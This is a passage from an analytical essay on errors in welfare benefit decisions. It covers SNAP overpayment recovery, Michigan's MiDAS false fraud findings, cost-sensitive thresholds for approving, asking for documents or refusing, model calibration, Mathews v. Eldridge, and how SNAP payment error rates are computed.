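A wrongful approval can hurt the person who received the money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025), a household that was overpaid SNAP benefits usually has to repay the excess, even when the agency made the mistake.

ABC13's *13 Investigates* (2026) describes two such cases in Texas. The state approved Jerralee King, 84, because of its own error and then asked her to repay nearly $9,000. Ethel Griffin, who works three jobs and is raising her 13-year-old godson, applied in person in December 2024 with all the required documents. Six months later, another caseworker told her that the first had failed to process some of her income. The state had paid her more than $2,500 when she was due $128, and it wanted $2,522 back.

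Griffin qualified for a small benefit, so her case isn't strictly a false acceptance, but the bill works the same way. She appealed and lost. She planned to pay $66.50 a month for three years, but missed some payments despite taking extra weekend shifts.

Griffin told ABC13 that she could have adjusted if the state had stopped her benefits. A correct decision in December would have left her short of food money, but she would have known it and could have looked for other help. Instead, she spent the benefits, assuming they were hers. She is now repaying them out of wages that were already too low.

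Donors who heard about the two women on television paid both debts, so third parties bore the cost in these cases. Most people with an overpayment don't get television coverage.

### Mistakes and fraud

The difference between error and fraud is intent. Boyd's neighbor has made an error if she forgets to mention her second job and committed fraud if she hides it to get benefits, though the payment is the same either way. According to APHSA's *Fraud Prevention & Response Efforts in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2026), mistakes by an agency or a household don't count as fraud unless someone formally establishes intent.

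Most of the overpayments that states try to recover appear to come from mistakes, according to official figures. The national figures below, from the Congressional Research Service, are the dollar amounts states sought to recover in fiscal year 2021. The Texas figures, which ABC13 obtained from the state, are counts of cases the state identified between January 2025 and January 2026.

| Cause | United States, 2021 | Texas, 2025–26 |
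|---|---|---|
| Household's mistake | $352 million (72%) | 10,139 cases (74%) |
| Agency's mistake | $85 million (17%) | 1,468 cases (11%) |
| Fraud | $54 million (11%) | 2,029 cases (15%) |

The national fraud figure includes people who sold their benefits, who may have qualified for them. Both sets of figures also cover only what the states found, so they leave out undetected fraud, and a state that rarely investigates its own staff will report few agency mistakes. The Congressional Research Service says SNAP fraud is rare according to the available data, but that no single figure covers all of it.

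States also never bill households for most of the money they overpay. The claims in the table come to about $491 million, while estimated overpayments in fiscal year 2023 were $10.7 billion. The years differ, and the larger figure includes overpayments to eligible households, but the gap is still very large. One reason for the gap is that the overpayment figure is estimated from a sample. FOX6's *SNAP* reports that states together review about 50,000 case files a year. Reviewers can correct the errors in those files, but they don't know which other households got too much.

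When an honest mistake leads to a wrongful approval, who pays depends partly on luck. Taxpayers bear the cost unless someone notices the error, in which case the household may spend years repaying the money.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's MiDAS system treated discrepancies as proof of fraud and accused people who had already claimed unemployment benefits. It wasn't screening new applications, so its error rates don't predict how often an AI system would wrongly refuse an applicant. The case is still useful because the consequences of its errors are unusually well documented.

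According to News From The States, critics say that MiDAS flagged any discrepancy, however minor, as fraud, gave people 10 days to respond, and averaged their income over time. Suppose someone earns $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other seven. Averaged over all 13 weeks, the wages come to about $460 a week, so the person appears to have been working while claiming unemployment benefits.

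Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. A later review of some of these cases found that 93 percent involved no fraud. News From The States credits this review to the state auditor, but Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) attributes it to the unemployment agency and the US Department of Labor, which reviewed 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the auditor found that only 8 percent of appeals upheld the fraud finding.

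The agency then reviewed the rest. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed. The computer alone had decided 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85 percent of those findings. In the other 22,589, an investigator had worked on a case the computer started, and the agency reversed 44 percent. Overall, it reversed about 70 percent, which is lower than 93 percent but still very high.

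Investigators may have had different kinds of cases, so the gap between 85 and 44 percent doesn't reliably measure what human review achieves. But it shows that a person can work on a case and still leave a wrong accusation in place.

A reversed fraud finding doesn't mean that the person was eligible. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency says that in most of the reversals, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat, so they owed the overpayment but not the fraud penalty. MiDAS had treated such errors as fraud. The 93 percent therefore doesn't measure how many people were entitled to their benefits.

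Some people had been entitled to all the benefits they received. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes one such case. Grant Bauserman collected benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014 the agency told him that he had been ineligible, had misled it and owed $19,910, including penalties and interest. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. That September it concluded that he had been eligible and honest, and it returned the money.

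The accusations also led to a backlog of appeals that peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). An attorney described people taking time off work to attend hearings in person, only to have their cases dismissed when they arrived.

At first, though, the state made money. Penalties and interest from people accused of fraud go into a state fund, and Michigan Public reports that these grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. Some of that came from real fraud. Lawmakers took $10 million from the fund to help balance the budget. But in 2017 the agency set out to refund more than $20.8 million, and State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement with people whose property the state had seized. The early revenue alone would have made the software look successful.

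### Organized fraud and the limits of recovery

During the pandemic, the same agency made the opposite error on a much larger scale. Detroit Free Press' *Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency paid up to $8.5B to fraudulent claims* reports that the agency had temporarily turned off a tool for detecting suspicious claims. In December 2023, the agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* reported charges against 162 people, 90 convictions and more than $90 million recovered, or about 1 percent of the upper estimate of $8.5 billion.

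Organized fraud can grow large because it can be repeated. An applicant who forgets to report a second job causes one wrong payment, but a criminal group that discovers which documents the software accepts can submit the same ones under a thousand stolen names. An office that estimates losses from wrongful approvals using only past honest mistakes will overlook the cost of such repeated fraud.

Efforts to recover money also fall most heavily on the wrong people. An agency can easily find someone like Griffin, who has a fixed address and a regular paycheck, while someone who used a stolen identity has neither. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan doled out $3.9 billion improper unemployment payments, audit says* reports that the state probably won't recoup most of the money in a separate audit finding. Two directors of the agency resigned over its handling of pandemic payments. Losses like these may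 also make voters less willing to pay for unemployment benefits, which would hurt people who never cheated, but that harm is much harder to measure.

### A ledger for $900

Suppose Boyd qualifies for $300 a month but the office refuses her for three months. Over the same three months, it wrongly pays her neighbor $300 a month because of an honest mistake about the second job, so each error involves $900.

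Boyd buys her groceries on a credit card that charges 2 percent a month, and for the next six months she can afford to pay only the interest, $108 in all. Reapplying takes her four hours, worth $60 at her wage of $15 an hour. The agency spends two hours of staff time on her second application and four on finding and collecting the neighbor's debt, and each hour costs it $40.

| Who pays | Boyd is refused | Neighbor is paid and never found out | Neighbor is paid and repays everything |
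|---|---|---|---|
| **Applicant** | −$1,068 | +$900 | $0 |
| **Agency** | −$80 | $0 | −$160 |
| **Taxpayers** | +$900 | −$900 | $0 |
| **Third parties** | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

In Boyd's case, taxpayers keep the $900 that she loses, so the net cost of the error is $248 in interest, time and staff work. If nobody discovers the neighbor's wrongful approval, the net cost is zero, because she gains what taxpayers lose. The error still does harm, because the money should by law have gone to someone else. If the office does discover it, taxpayers get their $900 back, but the agency spends $160 to recover it. The neighbor then has no gain or loss on paper, though repaying the money at Griffin's rate of $66.50 a month would take her 14 months.

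The table probably understates Boyd's losses, because the $108 of interest is right only if she never misses a payment. The San Francisco experiment is the closest comparison, since people who lost benefits there went without them for about 2.2 months and lost $521 on average in the first year. In the third year, about 11 or 12 more in every 100 of them were behind on a credit card than if they had kept their benefits. The table should list this as a risk rather than a sum of money, and some of the increase may come from losing Medicaid. The Los Angeles effects would be too large to use in the table, because people there lost an estimated 6.7 months of benefits worth $2,754.

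Several harms have no figure. Boyd might skip meals so her children can eat, or put off buying medicine. Her sister might need the money she lent Boyd, and her landlord might have a mortgage to pay. The neighbor might borrow from relatives to repay the office.

Distrust could cost the most. If the refusal convinces Boyd that applying is pointless and she does not reapply for another year, she loses another $3,600, four times what the original error cost her, and the office has no record that it still owes her anything.

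## Setting the threshold for approving, asking and refusing

The ledger measures each mistake after it has happened, but an office has to decide beforehand, using only a probability. Suppose software reads Teresa Boyd's file, which is missing a payslip, and estimates a 70 percent chance that she qualifies. Whether the office should pay her, ask for the payslip or refuse depends on how bad a wrongful approval would be compared with a wrongful rejection.

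### The basic rule

Let *p* be the probability that an applicant is eligible, *F* the cost of a false acceptance and *R* the cost of a false rejection. If the office approves, it makes a mistake whenever the applicant is ineligible, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. If it refuses, the expected cost is *pR*. Approving is cheaper when

(1 − *p*)*F* < *pR*, or equivalently *p* > *F*/(*F* + *R*).

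Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so the office doesn't need to know either one in dollars.

| Weighing of the errors | *F* | *R* | Approve when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false acceptance is nine times worse | 9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| A false acceptance is three times worse | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Both are equally bad | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| A false rejection is three times worse | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
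| A false rejection is nine times worse | 1 | 9 | 0.10 |

The table can also be read in reverse, to find the ratio that a threshold implies. An office that approves only people with at least a 90 percent chance of being eligible is acting as if one false acceptance were as bad as nine false rejections, even if nobody there chose that ratio.

The rule comes from cost-sensitive classification, the part of machine learning that deals with errors that do unequal harm. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general version and points out that it can be best to act as if something is true when it probably isn't. For example, a bank may sensibly block a large card payment that is probably genuine. In the same way, if a false rejection is three times as bad as a false acceptance, an office should approve someone with a 30 percent chance of being eligible. Suppose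 100 such people apply, and count each false acceptance as one unit of harm and each false rejection as three. Approving them all leads to 70 false acceptances, or 70 units of harm, while refusing them all leads to 30 false rejections, or 90 units.

Standard learning algorithms aim for the highest accuracy, which amounts to using a threshold of 0.5 and treating both kinds of error as equally bad. Researchers usually judge software by accuracy too. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, reviewed 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them. In the earlier example of 1,000 applications, the strict and loose payslip rules were both 88 percent accurate. If a false rejection is three times as bad as a false acceptance, the weighted errors total 90 × 3 + 30 = 300 for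 the strict rule and 30 × 3 + 90 = 180 for the loose one. If a false acceptance is three times as bad as a false rejection, the totals swap.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. Strictly, *F* is the cost of approving an ineligible person minus the cost of refusing that person, and *R* is the cost of refusing an eligible person minus the cost of approving them. If an office counts a wrong payment of $900 as a loss and also counts each correct refusal as $900 saved, it counts the same money twice, and *F* becomes $1,800. If *R* is $2,700, this mistake raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.40.

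### Asking for more evidence

An office can also put off the decision and ask for more evidence. Pattern-recognition systems can similarly decline to classify an unclear case. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for when to decline, known as Chow's rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes it out for two classes. If each error counts as a loss of 1 and declining as a fixed loss of *c*, the machine should decide only when *p* is above 1 − *c* or below *c*. With *c* = 0.2, it decides when *p* is above 0.8 or below 0.2 and declines in between.

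Asking an applicant for a document is different, because the cost depends on who receives the request. Some eligible people never answer, and some ineligible people answer and get through. The expected cost of asking is therefore

*b* + *p* · *d* · *R* + (1 − *p*) · *m* · *F*

Here *b* is the loss from the request itself, *d* is the share of eligible people who drop out, and *m* is the share of ineligible people who still pass. If each error has a loss of 1 and *d* and *m* are zero, this reduces to Chow's rule with *b* in place of *c*.

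With the invented values *F* = 1, *R* = 3, *b* = 0.05, *d* = 0.15 and *m* = 0.3, asking costs 0.35 + 0.15*p*, approving costs 1 − *p* and refusing costs 3*p*. If one unit is the $900 from the ledger, the request itself costs $45, or about an hour of staff time. Asking costs least when *p* is between about 0.12 and 0.57.

The office should approve Boyd, whose score is 0.7, because approving her has an expected loss of 0.30, compared with 0.455 for asking and 2.10 for refusing. Of 100 people with her score, 70 are eligible, so approving everyone would mean paying 30 people wrongly. Asking them all for a document would reduce that number to 9 but leave 10 or 11 eligible people unpaid.

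An agency that assumes *d* = 0 would ask whenever *p* is below about 0.93, so it would send Boyd a letter. The mistake is worse for people who look even more likely to qualify. Of 100 people with a score of 0.9, the request would stop 7 of the 10 who are ineligible, but also 13 or 14 of the 90 who are eligible. The agency would probably record those 13 or 14 as failing to respond, so it wouldn't see the problem in its own figures.

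| Share of eligible people who drop out (*d*) | Refuse below | Approve above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| 5% | 0.11 | 0.76 |
| 15% | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| 30% | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.30 |

If more than about 63 percent of eligible people drop out, asking is never the best choice at any score.

The value of a request also depends on *m*. If the program asks for a payslip it already has, an ineligible person can resend it as easily as anyone else, so *m* is close to 1. The office then pays for the request and loses eligible people without stopping ineligible ones.

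The formula covers a single request and assumes that the office approves everyone who passes. Someone who starts at a probability of 0.2 and sends the document rises to about 0.41, still below 0.57. If a second document would be just as informative, then by the same reasoning the office should ask again. About 28 percent of eligible people drop out over two requests, compared with 15 percent over one. So eligible people with low scores face more requests, and more of them drop out, even though the office applies one rule to everyone.

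Many people who drop out apply again and get their benefits later, as most did in the Los Angeles phone experiment, so the average loss from dropping out may be smaller than the loss from a lasting refusal. Even people who answer on time have to wait, so *b* should include their time and the harm from the delay.

An office doesn't always have all three choices. If the rules demand a particular document, the office can't skip asking for it, so the calculation is more useful to the people who write the rules. Refusing without asking is often illegal when the only problem is a missing document. If software can only approve applications, it would use just the upper threshold and send every application below it to a caseworker.

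### Stricter screening changes who applies

So far, we have assumed that the scores and the applicants stay the same. In Kleven and Kopczuk's model, the office compares a noisy measurement of earning ability with a cutoff. Making the measurement more precise changes both the scores and who applies, because applicants have to do more. In the simplest version, in which people don't mind risk, a person applies only if the benefit multiplied by their chance of approval is greater than the cost of applying.

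Suppose that Boyd and Marcus Hale are equally eligible for $900, but Hale's measurement is four times as noisy because of his two jobs and his repair business. The office then doubles the precision of its screening by adding an interview and more documents. (The chances below assume that the noise follows a normal distribution.)

| | Ordinary screening | Stricter screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of applying | $450 | $650 |
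| Lowest chance of approval worth applying for | 50% | 72% |
| Boyd's chance of approval | 84% | 98% |
| Hale's chance of approval | 60% | 69% |
| Who applies | Both | Boyd only |

Stricter screening would treat Hale more accurately, but he no longer applies. If half of all eligible people are like Boyd and half like Hale, the false rejection rate among eligible applicants falls from 28 percent to 2 percent, but the share of eligible people who receive the benefit also falls, from 72 percent to 49 percent. An office that tracked only its decisions would miss this second drop and think it had nearly solved the problem.

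Kleven and Kopczuk then consider a government that wants to reach as many poor people as possible with a fixed budget and a minimum benefit. If the budget is small, the government can spend it all on poor people and keep everyone else out, and if it is very large, the government can pay everybody. For budgets in between, the best program has all three errors: some eligible people don't apply, some apply and are rejected, and some ineligible people get the money.

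The government could still avoid every false acceptance, but only by making the application so unpleasant that better-off people don't apply. If the measurement is as likely to be too high as too low and people are indifferent to risk, the hassle must cancel out at least half the value of the benefit. Raising the cutoff a little is better, because at first it lets in very few better-off people and many more poor ones.

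The best program in the model therefore combines a generous cutoff with rigorous screening. In the main simulation, hassle cancels out 35 to 65 percent of the benefit's value. At that level, more rigorous screening reduces the number of poor people who get help, but it also keeps out better-off people, and the money saved pays for a more generous cutoff.

This isn't a good argument for making applications harder, because the government in the model gives no weight to applicants' hassle and spends nothing on screening. Kleven and Kopczuk offer the model mainly as an explanation of what governments do. It also assumes that more precise screening means more hassle for applicants, but software can weaken that link. If a program confirms Hale's wages from records the office already has, his measurement becomes less noisy and he has less to do. If it sends him five more requests, he has to do more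 work for the extra precision.

### When one threshold is unequal

Suppose 15 percent of eligible people drop out overall, but the rate differs sharply between two groups. Three-quarters of applicants have a scanner and a regular schedule, and only 5 percent of them drop out. The other quarter work shifts or have many documents to find, and 45 percent of them drop out.

An office that uses the average drop-out rate asks everyone with a score between 0.12 and 0.57. It should ask people in the first group up to a score of 0.76, but people in the second group only up to 0.32. At a score of 0.5, approving has an expected loss of 0.5. Asking lowers the loss to 0.275 in the first group but raises it to 0.875 in the second, so the office should approve people in the second group. Instead, it asks both groups, and an eligible person in the second group is nine times as likely to drop out as one in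 the first.

The harm from a false rejection can also differ between applicants. If missing a payment does three units of harm to one family but only one unit to another that has savings, the approval threshold under the basic rule is 0.25 for the first and 0.50 for the second. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) gives another reason for thresholds to differ, which is that the same score can correspond to different chances of a good outcome in different groups.

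However, there is a good case for using the same threshold for every group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues that it is often preferable to treat people with similar risks similarly, using the most accurate estimates available. It also shows that unequal error rates don't prove that a rule is unfair. Suppose an office approves everyone whose estimated probability of being eligible is above 0.25. One group has 100 people at 0.9 and 100 at 0.2, and another has 100 at 0.6 and 100 at 0.2. If the estimates are accurate, the office wrongly rejects 20 of 110 eligible people in the first group, or 18 percent, and 20 of 80 in the second, or 25 percent. These rates differ even though the office treats people with equal scores identically. To make them equal, it would have to reject people in one group whose scores would get them approved in the other.

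That argument works when an error does about the same harm to whoever suffers it. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a single threshold can fail in more complex settings, such as when a decision about one person also affects others. If 5 percent of one group and 45 percent of another drop out after a request for more information, people with similar scores in the two groups face different risks of harm, so there is no reason to expect one threshold to suit both.

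Separate thresholds for each race or sex would face a constitutional obstacle in the US, where, according to Corbett-Davies and Goel, the law treats government decisions based on such traits as presumptively suspect. An office can instead set thresholds by circumstances that cause people to drop out, such as the number of documents required, or lower *d* by giving more help to applicants who struggle.

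### When the score is wrong

All these thresholds depend on calibrated scores, meaning, for example, that 70 percent of applicants who score 0.7 qualify. Flores and colleagues assume a calibrated model when they state that the best threshold equals the cost ratio. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that if the model is overconfident, the effective threshold shifts and the decision-maker acts too often.

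The models in that guide return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text, which makes them attractive for triage. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) tested six versions of such models on artificial tasks, including prioritizing support tickets and recognizing phishing emails. None was calibrated across all the questions. Jev, a commercial model, was systematically underconfident, and when one kind of error mattered more than the other, using its probabilities could lead to worse decisions than taking its top answer. Rewording the same rule changed Jev's accuracy on ticket priority by up to 24 points.

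When Sharma and colleagues removed a line of information so that two priority levels became equally justified, Jev still put an average of 89 percent on a single level. A benefits model that behaved the same way could give Boyd's incomplete file a confident score without the payslip that the answer depends on. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that overconfident mistakes in one component carry straight into the next, so a misread payslip could distort the completeness check and then the triage.

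Poorly calibrated scores can still rank people correctly, and Elkan recommends using real outcomes to find a corrected threshold for them. Suppose the office wants to approve applicants whose probability of being eligible is above 0.57. If 57 percent of past applicants with a score of 0.75 turned out to be eligible, it should approve scores above 0.75. The thresholds for asking need the same care, because Chow's rule for setting them is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes separate thresholds for each class.

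But a benefits office often doesn't know the real outcomes. Suppose 100 people have the same profile as Hale and 80 of them qualify. The office asks all 100 for documents, and 45 percent of the eligible ones drop out, leaving 44. Six of the 20 ineligible people also get through. The records show 50 approvals out of 100, so software trained on them will estimate that people like Hale have a 50 percent chance of being eligible, when the true figure is 80 percent. It will keep asking them for documents, eligible people will keep dropping out, and the new records will appear to confirm the score. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this kind of problem label bias. Their example is software that predicts arrests rather than crimes, because nobody can observe all crimes.

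*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) suggests measuring bad calibration by the loss it causes in actual decisions. With *R* = 3, asking a person like Hale costs an expected 1.19 units, while approving him costs 0.20. Trusting the wrong score therefore costs 0.99 units per person, or about $890 if a unit is $900. The office could discover this only by checking whether some of the people who dropped out were eligible.

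### How to choose *F* and *R*

No formula can determine how bad each error is. For 100 people with Boyd's score of 0.7, asking instead of approving prevents 21 false acceptances, causes 10.5 false rejections and costs 5 units in requests. So the office should ask if a false rejection is less than about one and a half times as bad as a false acceptance, and approve if it is worse than that.

Someone who wants to protect the budget and public trust first would set *F* above *R*. A crude version of this view fails because it counts only public money. In the ledger, refusing Boyd saved taxpayers $900 and cost the agency $80, so *R* would be minus $820 and the office should refuse everybody. To rule out such cases, Elkan requires that an error always cost more than the correct decision.

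A better version of the argument is that money for social programs is limited. If a housing program can help only 500 families, each place given to an ineligible family is lost to an eligible one, so a false acceptance is in effect also a false rejection. Criminals may also exploit the same weakness a thousand times, which costs far more than one payment. And if voters stop trusting a program, lawmakers may cut it for everyone. With *F* = 3 and *R* = 1, the office would approve only above 0.91 and refuse below 0.54, so it would ask Boyd for the payslip.

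This argument is convincing for programs with waiting lists and for applications that show signs of a stolen identity. It is less convincing for Boyd, because SNAP doesn't have a fixed number of places and a missing payslip is weak evidence of organized fraud. Public trust also depends on more than stopping wrong payments. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked people in the UK about AI systems that would decide benefit claims faster but wrongly reject more applicants. Changes in trust in the government were more strongly linked to the extra rejections than to the time saved.

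Putting access first means setting *R* above *F*. Taxpayers share the cost of a wrong payment, while a wrongful refusal falls on one household that may have no savings and can then miss loan payments and lose other benefits. The office can also find a wrong payment in an audit months later, but a family that gives up disappears from its records. With *R* = 3 and *F* = 1, the office pays Boyd without the payslip. However, this argument sets no upper limit on *R*. At *R* = 99, the basic rule would approve anyone with more than a 1 percent chance of being eligible, and people who knew that would have little reason to fill in the form honestly.

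If the office weights losses by need, it doesn't have to pick one ratio for everyone. Losing $900 hurts Boyd more than it would hurt a person with $10,000 in the bank, because a dollar matters more to someone with less money. If *R* is 6 for Boyd, the office should approve her at any score above 0.41, including 0.7. If *R* is 1 for the person with savings, the office should ask for a payslip at 0.7. Need also affects *F*. Paying Boyd's neighbor by mistake is less bad than paying a criminal group, because she is only slightly over the income limit and the money still pays for food.

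This seems the most accurate account of the harm, but it is the hardest to apply. The office may have to ask for more documents to find out how much Boyd needs the money, and the people in most need may be least able to send them. The office should therefore use only what the file already contains, such as the number of children. This account also faces a legal objection, because once lawmakers have set an income limit, officials have no obvious authority to treat money paid to people above it as partly well spent.

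The last view is that a correct decision is a right, so the office shouldn't trade it for other benefits. Each person who qualifies is legally entitled to the benefit. If Boyd qualifies and the office refuses her, it doesn't help her that the same policy saved money or treated 99 other people correctly. On this view, the office can't refuse her just because she didn't reply. It would first have to try to find out her income itself, for example by calling her employer.

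This right can't be honored literally, though. If nothing can outweigh a false rejection, *R* is infinite, the threshold falls to zero and the office has to approve everyone, including people who plainly don't qualify. In Kleven and Kopczuk's model, too, any screening wrongly rejects somebody. An office can guarantee a fair procedure instead, but then someone has to decide how much procedure is enough.

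Who chooses the threshold also matters. Across 36 combinations of speed and error, Dong and colleagues found that for each week saved, people in the US would accept about 2.4 percentage points more false rejections, and people in the UK about 5. In both countries, current claimants were less willing than others to let AI decide, by nearly 6 points on a 100-point scale. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness, even when they were paid for accurate guesses in the UK study, while UK claimants' guesses about non-claimants were roughly right. The studies compared false rejections with waiting time, so they don't give a value for *R*/*F*. But they are a good reason to ask claimants directly, since a survey of the whole population mostly reflects people who will never face the error.

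### The due-process test in Mathews v. Eldridge

US courts have faced the question of how much procedure is enough. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Social Security Administration had stopped a man's disability benefits after a state agency concluded that he was no longer disabled. Eldridge argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing before the payments stopped. According to the opinion in U.S. Reports, the official record of Supreme Court decisions, a court must consider three things:

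1. the private interest at stake
2. the risk that the current procedure will wrongly take it away, and how much an additional safeguard would probably help
3. the government's interest, including the cost and work that the safeguard would involve

A calculation like the one for the threshold can be applied to procedures instead of individual applicants. A safeguard that costs *g* per case and lowers the chance of a wrongful refusal by *q* is worth having when *qR* > *g*, where *R* is the cost of a wrongful refusal. For example, if half an hour of a caseworker's time costs $20 and *R* is $2,700, a half-hour file review before every denial pays for itself when it prevents one wrongful refusal in 135 cases.

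The Court decided that Eldridge was not entitled to a hearing before his disability benefits ended. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it had required one for welfare recipients, who might otherwise lose their only means of living while they waited. The Court reasoned that disability benefits don't depend on financial need, and that doctors' reports are easier to judge on paper than a welfare recipient's credibility. It accepted that a person wrongly cut off might wait over a year for a hearing and decision, but it judged the risk of error by "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions."

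That risk was hard to measure because the reversal rate depended on which decisions were counted. It ranged from 58.6 percent of appealed reconsideration decisions to 3.3 percent overall. The Court considered the figures relevant but not decisive.

The case offers some support for all four views. The Court said that the cost of protecting people who are probably undeserving may in the end come "out of the pockets of the deserving," which is the strongest form of the budget argument. But it also said that financial cost alone can't settle the matter, and in comparing the case with *Goldberg*, it gave more protection to people in greater need. In dissent, Justice Brennan objected that the Court was speculating about how little Eldridge would suffer. The Eldridge family had in fact lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and all of them were sleeping in one bed. Brennan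 also argued that when lawmakers create a disability benefit without a test of need, they presume that the recipient needs it, and judges shouldn't second-guess that.

Boyd's case falls between the two precedents. A payslip is a routine document, like a medical report, so a full hearing before a request would add little. But her benefit depends on need, as in *Goldberg*. The Court also reasoned that a family like Eldridge's could turn to food stamps if its income fell too low. Boyd is applying for that same benefit, now called SNAP, so she has less to fall back on. The test would therefore seem to favor cheap safeguards for her, such as a specific notice and a person who checks the file before a denial. But the test doesn't settle what the Constitution requires here, because Eldridge was already receiving benefits and Boyd is a new applicant.

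### When nobody agrees on the costs

An office can often act without agreeing on an exact ratio. Flores and colleagues recommend judging a model over the range of costs that people consider plausible, rather than at one cost or over all possible costs. Suppose the staff agree only that a false rejection is between two and six times as bad as a false acceptance. The earlier values for *b*, *d* and *m* then give the following thresholds.

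| | Refuse below | Approve above |
|---|---|---|
| *R* = 2 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| *R* = 6 | 0.06 | 0.41 |

Everyone in the room would approve an applicant who scores above 0.65 and would ask one who scores between 0.18 and 0.41. They disagree only about applicants who score between 0.41 and 0.65 or between 0.06 and 0.18. If few applicants have such scores, the choice of ratio matters little. If many do, managers should choose the ratio openly, because otherwise whoever configures the software will choose it.

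*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) avoids having to specify error costs by limiting how often the software may decline to decide. A benefits office could cap the share of applicants it asks for more information. A cap is easy to enforce, but it doesn't ensure that the right people are asked, so it works better as an extra limit alongside thresholds than as a replacement for them.

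Reducing the share of people who drop out, *d*, can do more than refining the estimate of *R*. The expected loss from asking depends on *d* and *R* only through their product, so halving either one has the same effect. An office can measure *d* with an experiment and lower it with clearer letters, longer deadlines or a staffed phone line. If such help cut *d* from 15 to 5 percent, the expected loss from asking Boyd for her payslip would be 0.245, less than the 0.30 from approving her without it. Asking her would then be right as long as a false rejection was less than about four and a half times as bad as a false acceptance, which people who prioritize the budget and people who prioritize access could both accept.

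## How official error rates shape what the software looks for

Even if an office never decides how to weigh wrongful rejections against wrongful approvals, the government that funds it may already have done so through how it grades the office's work. The US government publishes two error rates for SNAP. The payment error rate covers households that receive benefits, and from October 2027 it will determine how much of those benefits each state has to pay for. The case and procedural error rate covers refusals, closures and suspensions, and no comparable amount of money depends on it. A state that buys software to improve its results therefore has an obvious reason to use it to look for payment errors.

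### How a state gets its payment error rate

Every month, each state draws a random sample of households receiving SNAP. Reviewers go through each file, interview the household again and work out what it should have received. *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* (Bauer and Schanzenbach, 2026) reports that reviewers get more time and information for each case than the original caseworker had. In fiscal year 2023, they examined 45,467 cases, out of 22.2 million households on the program.

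The reviewer then compares the correct benefit with the actual payment. An underpayment counts as an error just as an overpayment does. If the household was eligible, the reviewer ignores a difference of $58 or less, a tolerance that USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* (2025) raised from $57 for fiscal year 2026. If the household was ineligible, the whole payment counts, however small. Corinth (2026), in *Paying for Payment Errors*, writes the rate as

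*R* = Σ *f*(*Bᵢ*) / Σ *Bᵢ*

Here *Bᵢ* is the benefit that household *i* received and *f*(*Bᵢ*) is the error that counts. (*R* is a rate here; in the last section it was the cost of a false rejection.) The invented sample below shows how the rate works.

| Household | Correct benefit | Paid | Error that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible, paid correctly | $300 | $300 | $0 |
| Eligible, slightly overpaid | $300 | $350 | $0 |
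| Eligible, overpaid | $300 | $400 | $100 |
| Eligible, underpaid | $400 | $300 | $100 |
| Boyd's neighbor, ineligible | $0 | $300 | $300 |
| **Total** | | **$1,650** | **$500** |

The error rate is $500 / $1,650, or about 30 percent. Teresa Boyd isn't in the table because reviewers draw this sample only from households that receive benefits. She qualified for $300, but the office refused her. If her lost $300 counted as an error, the rate would be 48 percent.

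Federal reviewers then recheck about a third of the state's sample. If they find larger errors than the state found in the same files, USDA raises the state's overall error rate to match. Under the federal regulation *Determination of State agency program performance* (eCFR), USDA also raises the rate of a state that completes less than 98 percent of its required reviews, which makes it harder for states to lower their rates by leaving difficult cases unfinished.

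California paid $12.6 billion in SNAP benefits in fiscal year 2025 and had a payment error rate of 10.93 percent, according to Corinth. That implies about $1.38 billion in errors. To get below 6 percent on the same spending, California would have to cut its errors by about 45 percent, to under $756 million.

USDA (2026) puts the national error rate for 2025 at 10.62 percent, or $10.1 billion. Bergh and Rosenbaum (2026), in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families*, split this into 9.28 percent for overpayments and 1.33 percent for underpayments (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). Most overpayments go to households that qualify for SNAP but receive too much, so the rate is not an estimate of fraud or of how many recipients are ineligible.

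### What the rate for refusals measures

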